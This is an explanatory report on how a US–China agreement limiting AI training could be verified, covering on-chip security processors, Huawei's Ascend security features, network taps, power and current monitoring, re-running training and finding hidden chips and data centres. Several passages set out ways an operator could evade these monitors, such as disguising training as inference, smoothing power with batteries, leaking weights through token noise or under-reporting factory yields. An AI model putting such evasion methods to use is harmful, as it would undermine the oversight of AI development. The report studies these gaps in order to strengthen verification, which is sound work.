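A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed security processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would check what the AI chip does and could enforce agreed rules. The inspected state could then keep making its own AI chips if both sides trusted the processor and enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider four ways to establish that trust in *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA.

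The quickest option is to vet an existing security design. Governments could start with open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which has a public root-of-trust design. Commercial designs are less suitable because companies build them to resist weaker attackers and often tie them closely to their other products. Even an open design could contain a subtle weakness that its designers inserted deliberately. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. China would probably raise both cases.

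A new design made jointly would remove some of this suspicion. Engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other, so an odd choice with no good reason would stand out. This would take time and require close cooperation between states that don't trust each other. It would also provide less assurance about the enclosure than about the processor, because engineers can prove things about logic, but physical tamper protection is a much less mature field. One side could know about a weakness in the enclosure that the other overlooks.

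If the two sides can't work together, they could each make a processor to the same specification and put both in every device. The device would lock unless all their outputs matched. A Chinese backdoor would then be useless unless the American processor produced the same false output. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around whatever compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think a rise in the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost would be tolerable. More awkwardly, either processor could lock the device by producing a wrong output, so a state might hesitate to run its most important data centres on machines that a rival's component can stop. Countries outside the two blocs would also have to trust the blocs not to collude.

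In the last arrangement, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's chips. American engineers would make the enclosures for Ascends and Chinese engineers those for Nvidia's GPUs, so each side would have a strong motive to make its enclosures hard to open. The maker might leave itself a secret way in, but would have trouble using it if the other side kept the maker away from the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this arrangement to the processor. If China's devices contained an American processor, a deliberate flaw in its licensing function might let Washington restrict Chinese computing in ways that Beijing never agreed to.

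Different parts can use different solutions. For example, an open processor design that both sides have vetted could sit inside a jointly designed enclosure. The Bochum results suggest another advantage of a separate component. If the processor doesn't need the latest manufacturing process, the parties could choose an older one whose cells are easier to tell apart. Of the four cell libraries, only the 65-nanometre one had no two cells whose visible contact points matched exactly.

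Someone also has to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each major bloc on site, and manufacturing machines that make only the approved design unless an international body authorises another. Testing laboratories and customers would receive chips at random, so that nobody could direct a compromised batch to a particular data centre. Most of these measures require the host country to admit foreign inspectors, but only to the factory that makes the security processor. For this purpose, inspectors would not need access to the SMIC lines that make Ascend dies.

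### How many altered chips a sample would catch

Since scanning destroys a chip, inspectors can examine only a few. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and scanning some of those in detail. If *n* devices are altered and each device has a probability *p* of selection, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − p)^*n*

The term (1 − *p*) is the chance that a given altered device escapes selection, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that they all do. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote labels the whole expression as the chance that none is sampled, but their worked example uses it correctly.)

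The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered device they pick. If they recognise it only with probability *q*, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. With *p* = 1/1000, this gives:

| Altered devices | Detection if inspectors always recognise one | Detection if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

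Whether these odds are good enough depends on what the altered devices could do. Suppose each one lets one 910C evade the rules. At 40% of rated capacity, 1,000 such chips would need more than a year to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and 3,000 would need about four months. A state that wanted to finish quickly would therefore have to alter so many devices that it would face a high risk of discovery. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from a protected system might take only one compromised device, and sampling would almost never find it.

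Inspectors could sample more devices, but they would have to select about 3% of production to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered devices. If they sampled the Ascends themselves, that would be about 44,000 of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, compared with 1,500 at the lower rate. Sampling a cheap security component at 3% would be much easier to accept.

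The selection must also be random. The calculation is not valid if the factory knows which chips the inspectors will take or can swap them on the way to the laboratory. The inspectors must also draw from every chip the factory made, so the calculation does not cover chips that the state never declared.

The recognition assumption matters most when the state controls the designer. A backdoor in the official design would be in every chip, so inspectors would approve any chip they sampled because it matched the design perfectly. In the formula, *q* is then zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many chips they destroy. Sampling can detect a factory's changes to an honest design, but inspectors can find a backdoor that the designer put there only by searching the design itself.

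### The security features of Huawei's chips

Huawei already offers most of the features on which on-chip verification would build. In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) describes these protections for its Ascend chips:

- a built-in root of trust, with secure boot
- remote attestation, which covers the software on the chip and its running state
- a protected environment that keeps models and user data away from the host computer and its administrators
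- automatic clearing of the chip's memory between one user's task and the next
- scrambling of a model's weights and the user's data, which slows the system by about 5% or less

Huawei also reports that the boot and security firmware has passed evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. It plans to extend confidential computing from single machines to whole clusters. Huawei's documentation for the Kunpeng 950, a general-purpose processor that runs alongside Ascends, describes attestation and a way to bring attached devices into the protected environment.

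These features, like Nvidia's attestation service, suit a customer who trusts the chipmaker, but a rival state has to doubt it. Certified firmware gives a foreign verifier some reassurance about ordinary mistakes, but the Intel security module that a graduate student broke in 2020 also had a high official certification.

The Chinese government runs its own assessment of whether processors are "secure and reliable". Its 2026 results listed AI chips separately for the first time, according to IT168's *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026). Huawei's Ascend 950 reached the second of three levels, and Baidu's Kunlun M100 reached the first. DIGITIMES (2026) also reported the Ascend's result. The second level makes it possible to use a chip for sensitive work such as government AI models.

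For Washington, this would amount to the inspected state vouching for its own chips. The criteria also conflict with a foreign verifier's needs, because the top level depends partly on whether the key stages of design and production happen inside China. The more stages happen there, the fewer independent companies have seen the chip.

Huawei has more reason than it did a year ago to convince foreign customers that its chips are secure. Its cloud division opened a service based on Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A foreign bank may want better evidence than Huawei's word that nobody can read its data, so independent testing would help to sell the service. But cloud customers can only send inputs to the chip and study the outputs. They can't cut it open. Huawei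 also promised in September 2025 to make its CANN software and development tools open source, which would help programmers use the chips but wouldn't disclose the circuits.

Huawei's root of trust and secure boot could serve a foreign verifier if Huawei disclosed the security module, let inspectors scan samples of it and gave up sole control of the firmware key. The inspectors would not need a new kind of chip if the existing chips passed the scan and could accept a new key. Without these concessions from Huawei, the features would mainly help Beijing supervise Chinese companies, and the chips' reports would be useful to Washington only to the extent that it believed Beijing wanted to enforce the agreement.

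Some chip security features could make inspection harder. Encryption between chips protects a customer's data from a dishonest administrator, but it would also hide that data from a network tap inspectors put on the cable. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could switch off confidential computing during regular work, or release the keys only to chips it supervises.

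## What can be checked from outside the chip, whoever made it?

An inspector who doesn't trust the data an Ascend chip reports can still use off-chip verification, which measures what goes into the chip and what comes out with devices such as network taps and power meters. The inspector can buy the parts from trusted suppliers, and both sides can vet a power meter much more easily than an AI chip.

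Checking from outside the chip removes most of the dependence on its maker. Huawei would not have to protect a signing key or sign honest firmware, and inspectors could fit measuring devices to existing chips. But to interpret the measurements, the verifier has to know how fast the chip calculates, what its instructions do and how it rounds numbers, and this information usually comes from the maker.

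The inspected state has to let the devices in and will worry that they are there for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them off the internet and physically limiting how much data they can send. They also warn that small margins of error may require one device per chip, which would mean about 1.5 million devices for Huawei's 2026 output alone. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

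The verifier wants to know whether the operator's declarations are true and whether the chips did any undeclared work. Re-running declared work can only check the declarations, and power meters mainly help find undeclared work. Network taps could in principle do both.

### Tapping the cables

Large AI jobs run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a record of the traffic is also a partial record of the work. Baker and colleagues sketch this procedure:

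1. Inspectors fit tamper-evident taps to the cables and look for any other route by which the chips could communicate.
2. Each tap saves random samples of the traffic, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate.
3. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier runs some of these kernels to check that the chip's instructions do what the maker says.
4. The verifier compares the samples with the code, data and model that the operator declared.

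Step 3 reduces the remaining dependence on the maker. If Huawei's documentation misdescribed an instruction, the verifier's result would differ from the recorded one. Nobody has solved step 4. A verifier could work out what traffic the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic, but neither method is complete.

Taps are easier to add between servers than between individual chips. Chips exchange data at terabytes per second over connections that are often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the system to tap them. Servers exchange data at roughly 100 gigabytes per second over more standard equipment, but taps there miss everything that stays inside a server.

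Even the slower connections carry too much data to store in full. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. At 10 terabytes per second, it would fill the drive in a tenth of a second. Even at the slower speed, a tap would record 8.6 million gigabytes a day. Keeping one part in 10,000 would reduce that to 864 gigabytes, which fits on one drive. A site with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, with one tap on each server, would then need 1,250 drives a day. A hidden training run exchanges data for weeks, so even this small sample would contain plenty of its traffic.

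Huawei's large systems make tapping harder. CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend chips, and a tap outside the system would record none of the traffic inside it. At 40% of rated capacity, one system of 910Cs would need about 2.7 years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to link several systems across tapped cables. But a single system could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three months without sending any training data past a tap.

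### Watching the link to the outside world

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect a data centre to the outside. A gateway computes fingerprints of all content that passes through and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility for checking. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

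The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter divides the light in the verifier's fibre, giving the operator a copy of every message so it can confirm that only fingerprints leave the building. The gateway also removes places where the operator could hide messages. It overwrites spare fields in the traffic with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and it releases data on a fixed schedule.

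The gateway would make it harder to get the results of a secret job out of the building, but would not stop the job. Even if the verifier re-ran a language model's answers, the operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one), because repeated calculations don't always match exactly. In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

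Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler idea of making the connection too slow for large-scale training. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else. Suppose that link carries one gigabit a second. Answers to users would need 0.4 gigabits a second, based on Cankaya and colleagues' figures of 2,000 tokens a second per chip and about 200 bytes per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights across several such groups normally means exchanging updates for all the weights at every step. At two bytes per weight, each exchange would take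 27 minutes instead of about a second.

This limit works the same way on Ascends and H100s, and the verifier doesn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably build it with minor changes to existing technology. But developers are learning to train models with much less communication between sites, so a limit that works today may later be too loose.

### Re-running a random part of the work

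Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To test a declared run, the verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the results. Shavit's plan used the same check on weights that the chip's firmware had fingerprinted. Without trustworthy firmware, the operator supplies all the checkpoints and could invent them.

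The verifier needs the operator's code, data and model for this test, so Baker and colleagues propose running it in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides secure. The verifier provides and guards the computers. The inspected state controls the space around them, blocks radio signals, checks people as they leave and limits how much information goes out. The verifier might leave with only a yes-or-no answer. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

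The verifier's cluster can be much smaller than the site being checked. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 50 of them. That takes 5 × 10²³ operations, or about two weeks on 1,000 H100s. If the operator had faked 5% of the segments, the verifier would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of the fakes.

A cheat may need to invent far less, though. An operator could join the records of two different runs so that only the segment at the join was false, and a sample of 50 would then have a 5% chance of finding it. The verifier therefore also needs cheap tests for every segment, such as checking that the weights don't jump suddenly. Baker and colleagues describe several other defences:

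- The operator has to use verifiably random starting weights and a random order for the training data, which makes it harder to construct a false history backwards from a finished model.
- The verifier checks that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was trained on most recently, as real models do.
- The verifier examines the code, because a fake training program could simply copy in finished weights hidden in the data. Such a program would give the same result every time.

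Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has shown that any set of them rules out every fake. Random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns. Re-running can't reveal a job the operator never declared.

### Repeating an Ascend's work on other chips

If the original work ran on Ascends, the verifier has to decide which chips to use for the repeat.

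A verifier could rerun the operator's program on Nvidia chips. The operator would first have to convert the program, and the results would still differ slightly because different chips round numbers and order additions differently. The verifier would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and an operator who cheats could try to keep the difference within that limit. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which a chip's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, but differences between two makers' designs are a separate source of error.

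The verifier could instead use Ascends, perhaps taken at random from the data centre under inspection. Cankaya and colleagues point out that running a finished model can already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, kernels and batch size are the same. But a backdoor in the chip could affect both the original run and the repeat. The verifier could reduce this risk by surrounding the Ascends with processors and network chips from suppliers it trusts, and by repeating some of the tests on another maker's hardware. Baker and colleagues note that for a program with only one correct output, this cross-check would force a backdoored chip to behave exactly like one without a backdoor.

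A verifier could avoid running the suspect Ascend chip by emulating it in ordinary software. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated that emulation would be around 10,000 times slower, so imitating one second of the chip's work would take nearly three hours on comparable hardware. That makes it practical only for tiny samples. Cankaya and colleagues cite work on precise software models of Nvidia's AI arithmetic units, but a verifier would need equivalent models of Huawei's.

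### Adding up the computing

Compute accounting can expose an undeclared job, but only if the verifier can estimate from outside how many operations the chips performed.

Take a site with 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. They run for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, at 40% of their rated speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

If the verifier's estimate of a month's work could be wrong by 10%, the operator could hide about 10²⁴ operations that month without leaving a clear discrepancy. By doing this every month, the operator could hide more than 10²⁵ operations within a year. The margin is bigger at bigger sites. At Horinger, which has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 10% of a month's work would be about 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

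The amount of computing needed for a given capability has been falling, so an operator can do more with the same 10²⁴ operations. Once that amount has fallen tenfold, the hidden margin is enough to reproduce a model that originally took 10²⁵. This would take a little over three years if the requirement halved every year, or about two if it fell by two-thirds every year. An agreement would then need more precise measurements to keep the same protection. Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip methods to suit the early years of an agreement best, when a small undeclared share does less harm.

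They propose three ways to make the estimate:

| Method | What the verifier measures | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | How long the chips were active | How efficiently the declared work could have run |
| Energy | How much electricity the chips used | How much energy each operation took |
| Electrical pattern | How the power or current varied over time | Whether other work can produce the same pattern |

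The chip-hours method can make an honest but inefficient operator look guilty. If the verifier assumes 40% efficiency and the operator achieves only 30%, declared work that took 30 days should have taken 22.5, which leaves 7.5 days unexplained. But if the verifier accepts 30% as normal, an operator who secretly reaches 40% gains 7.5 days for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the efficiency it assumes.

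This method also depends on the chip's true speed. If Huawei sold a chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second that could really do 20% more, the site in the example would finish its declared work in 25 days. The remaining five days would provide about 2 × 10²⁴ hidden operations, twice the 10% margin. Better power meters wouldn't correct an estimate based on chip-hours and a false speed, so inspectors would still have to test the chip's speed themselves.

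### What an energy reading can miss

More calculation takes more energy, but the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia A100s, depending mainly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the highest energy per operation was twice the lowest, largely because of the values in the calculation.

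An operator can exploit this by running the declared job on numbers that take little energy to process and using the saved energy for hidden work. When the researchers tested this, a dishonest job used the same total energy as an honest one while also performing hidden calculations equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

They also calculated an upper limit on what a cheat could hide, and how far it falls as the verifier learns more. Here are the results as a share of peak capacity, with the equivalent for 30 days at the 10,000-chip site:

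| What the verifier knows | Largest hidden share | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the chip's clock speed and the energy cost of the declared work, from a re-run | 0.34 | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads they measured | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that the chip stayed ready for work throughout | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

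The share can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. The last column is only a rough guide, since Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips and haven't yet extended the calculation to a whole data centre. Even with every restriction in place, the hidden amount is larger than the 10% margin in the example. An energy meter alone would allow much more hidden work.

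Lowering the limit from 1.16 to 0.34 is especially doubtful for domestic chips. It requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no method for reading that independently is ready to use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's re-run uses almost the same energy per operation as the original. The researchers suggest, but did not measure, a larger difference for chips from different vendors, which would raise the limit to about 0.54.

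Some of the limits are pessimistic. A single schedule may not be able to combine all the worst cases. The fastest hidden work also used 8-bit whole numbers, which the researchers consider unsuitable for the initial training of a leading model. If the hidden work had to use a 16-bit format, the top figure would fall to 0.66. Other simplifications favour the verifier. The energy readings came from a counter on the chip, whereas an outside meter would also pick up cooling and power conversion. The calculation also takes peak speeds from Nvidia's specifications, so a version for Ascends would need Huawei's figures or independent tests.

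### Recognising work from its electrical pattern

A record of how current changes over time contains more information than an energy total. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 other workloads, then trained software to classify them. The software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

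They also disguised training as inference in four ways. Detection software trained on the other disguises caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of added weights, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a check for a short dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

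A classifier of this kind needs labelled examples of training, and examples from an H200 may not work for an Ascend. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an approach that may transfer more easily to other makers' chips. The verifier needs recordings only of permitted work, made on the inspected chips themselves, and raises an alarm when the current later looks different. On one H200, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The test used a single small model, and the operator did not adapt its tactics to the monitor.

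Recording on the operator's chips also gives the operator a chance to cheat. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing during the recording, perhaps by controlling the software themselves.

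One power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the regular power swings of large training runs. About once a second, thousands of chips switch together from calculating, which takes more power, to exchanging results, which takes less. Inference has no such regular pattern. The detector was tested on simulated power readings, not at a real site. When the operator did not try to hide the training, it found at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two readings a second.

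Of eight ways to hide a run's rhythm, only large changes in the amount of work per step often defeated the detector. With the most effective version, 13% of runs escaped detection for a full day. In a small test with real training, that version needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

A large battery or other energy store could be a cheaper way to hide the pattern of power use, because it could smooth out the power before it reached the meter. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to put the meter between the store and the chips. The meter could also raise false alarms, because it detects a regular cycle, and some inference jobs and power controllers produce one too.

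The rhythm comes from how developers train models across many chips, so it should also appear in a data centre full of Ascends. But the hardware experiments described here used only Nvidia chips, and none of their devices were fitted to a working data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor clips around a power cable, so anyone with an Ascend server and suitable cables could try the same experiment without Huawei's help.

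## Could a state with its own chip factories hide some of the chips?

Inspectors can clip a current sensor to an Ascend server only if they know the server exists. Every check described so far, on the chip or outside it, starts from a list of chips. If the state leaves some chips off the list, inspectors could verify all the others perfectly and still miss a forbidden training run.

When a country imports its AI chips, outsiders can compile much of the inventory themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the world's AI computing mainly from the revenue that Nvidia, AMD and other sellers report. Customs records also help. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in September 2026 the group found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. But if SMIC makes a chip for Huawei and Huawei installs it in Inner Mongolia, the chip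 crosses no border and appears in no foreign company's accounts.

Outsiders can still learn something about Chinese-made chips from the makers' published reports. ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from these reports and expected more detail from companies planning to go public. A government that wanted to hide chips could have the makers leave them out of the reports.

### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

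- keeping monitored chips compliant
- bringing every newly made chip under monitoring
- finding existing chips that nobody monitors

They then ask what happens to each task when a violation requires less computing. The first becomes more expensive but remains possible, because inspectors monitor known chips one by one. The second also remains possible, because tracking a chip from the factory works the same way whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100.

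The third task fails first because a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and there are far more ordinary buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten also found that existing treaty proposals focus more on the first task than on the other two. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, likewise puts the search for covert projects in a separate group.

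Success at the second task makes the third much easier. If every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. If a factory keeps supplying chips in secret, the search has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Concentrated production, but in one country

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about the second task because AI chip production depends on TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. In the worst case, governments could halt production at these firms.

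Huawei can at least partly avoid each of these supply bottlenecks, because SMIC makes Huawei's processors on older lithography machines and CXMT and XMC supply memory. The assumption that supply is concentrated therefore holds for most of the world's AI computing, but not for the chips that a Chinese government could most easily hide.

Only a few Chinese companies make the processors and the HBM, so inspectors with full access would have few plants to watch. But only the Chinese government can grant that access or order the plants to stop. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Foreign governments could enforce a halt at a Chinese factory only indirectly, for example by withholding equipment.

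For now, a state is more likely to hide chips by under-reporting the output of a known factory than by building a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build covertly. They don't examine under-reporting, because they assume that each government carries out its part and leave open how the United States and China would check each other.

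### Counting chips as they are made

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain has fewer places to watch. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a search would have to find small ones too.

A count could work like this:

1. At the fabrication plant, inspectors and cameras record how many wafers enter the line, how many working AI dies come out and how many the plant scraps.
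2. At the memory plant, inspectors count the finished HBM stacks.
3. At the packaging plant, they check that the number of finished chips matches the dies and memory that arrived, and enter each chip's serial number in a registry.
4. The registry follows the chip through testing and transport to a declared data centre, and records any later move.
5. Inspectors at the data centre compare the chips in the racks with the registry.

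Inspectors need several of these counts, because a factory could explain away a gap in one. If they counted only wafers, for example, the factory could hide chips by understating its yield. A standard 300 mm wafer fits about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies. At the 35% yield calculated earlier for dies of that size, about 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. If the factory declared a yield of 35% when the true figure was just under 37%, it could hide 5% of its output without using extra wafers. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the good dies and examine the scrap.

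Secret production would also take up little of a factory's time. SMIC would need about 3,500 wafers to make 88,000 undeclared 950s. At its estimated capacity at the end of 2025, that would take less than two and a half days, and the plant could present those wafers as phone chips.

Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a useful cross-check because HBM is scarce and goes mostly into AI chips. But the count would miss every 950PR, about half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026, because that chip uses a different type of memory, which also has many other uses. Lithography machines are easier to track than memory because they are large, expensive and few. They show how much a factory could make, but not how much of that capacity goes to AI chips.

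*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval, and adds a third group that depends on rules for the hardware itself. For Chinese production, the division between the first two looks roughly like this:

| What a verifier wants to count | What foreign states can learn without consent | What they need access to learn |
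|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Foreign makers' sales to China | Chinese-made machines, and what each machine prints |
| Fabrication plants | New buildings and extensions, from satellite images | Wafers, yields and chip designs |
| HBM | Foreign makers' declared exports | Output of CXMT and XMC |
| Packaging | Imports of foreign tools | Number of finished chips |
| Registered chips | Whatever the state publishes | Whether each serial number matches a real chip |
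| Data centres | Location and approximate power of large sites | Number of chips inside |

The evidence from foreign sales records is also likely to shrink as Chinese factories buy more of their machines from domestic suppliers, which Beijing has reportedly told them to do.

Many treaty proposals would set up a chip registry without a reliable way to check that new chips are entered. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. A rival of China can check a Chinese registry against sales by American or Taiwanese chipmakers, but if the chips are made in China and there are no factory inspections, the registry would contain only what Beijing chose to enter.

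### Chips that already exist

An agreement would also have to cover chips that China made or bought before it took effect. ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese makers has a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. If the true figure were 904,000 and Beijing declared 850,000, outside estimates couldn't show that any were missing. Smuggled chips add uncertainty, since the top of Epoch AI's range for them is more than five times the bottom.

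Even an honest total can be hard to interpret. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) at the end of 2025. That would equal about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit. A useful declaration would have to list the chips by model, serial number and site.

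The draft treaty would require parties to centralise even small clusters, of about 100 H100s, immediately. Its commentary describes a staged alternative, in which parties would have ten days to declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would give intelligence services time to improve their search methods before they had to look for small sites. For chips outside any large cluster, the draft requires only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales, on the assumption that few would be unaccounted for.

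That assumption is reasonable for private owners, but a state could prepare for years before it signed. It could put chips in storage or report working chips as broken. ChinaTalk's estimate doesn't subtract worn-out chips, so outsiders have no figure to check such a report against. Inspectors would have to see the chips reported as broken before removing them from the registry.

Chip parts, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), can also go missing. Chinese companies had stockpiled so much foreign HBM by the end of 2024 that less than 4% of it would equip 58,000 Ascend 910Cs, which together have the computing capacity of 44,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026, but no foreign inspector has counted what is left.

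### How much can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how much can be learned from open sources. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, but it had located sites holding only 15% of the total. The figures measure H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

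Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company, but it attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the bound is accurate only if the production total is, and for Ascend chips that total depends partly on figures from China, the country under suspicion. Epoch AI's figure for China also excludes smuggled chips.

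Epoch AI has since located many more sites. Its *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its *AI data centers* gave an estimate of 44% in September, spread over 86 sites. The earlier figure of 15% was therefore low mostly because the group had done less searching. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so most of the capacity it hasn't located is probably not hidden.

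Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. If all three were as large as Horinger, they would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents, less than a seventh of ChinaTalk's estimate of the AI computing power inside China a year earlier.

To find AI data centres, Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a building permit, then looks for the site in satellite images. It recognises the data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. A secret site would have no announcement and perhaps no public permit, so analysts would have to search without knowing where to look.

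Satellite images can correct false or outdated announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data centre in the UAE and one in Tennessee with what the companies had published, and found inconsistencies at both.

### How small is too small to see?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers or chillers, which are rare on such small buildings. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or supermarket's. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

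The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other data.

Domestic chips make the search somewhat easier because they use more power for the same computing performance. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could run Ascend chips equivalent to only about 4,800 H100s, less than half the number of H100s it could run.

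These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Some ordinary data centres also show little from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

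A state could also put the chips beside a smelter or chemical plant, where heavy, steady electricity use is normal. Utility records would reveal little there, even if the state handed them over, and a site with its own private power plant would not appear in them at all. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace to them.

Underground sites are even harder to detect. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from pumps and fans, but someone has to place them near an already suspected site, and the operator can dampen the vibration.

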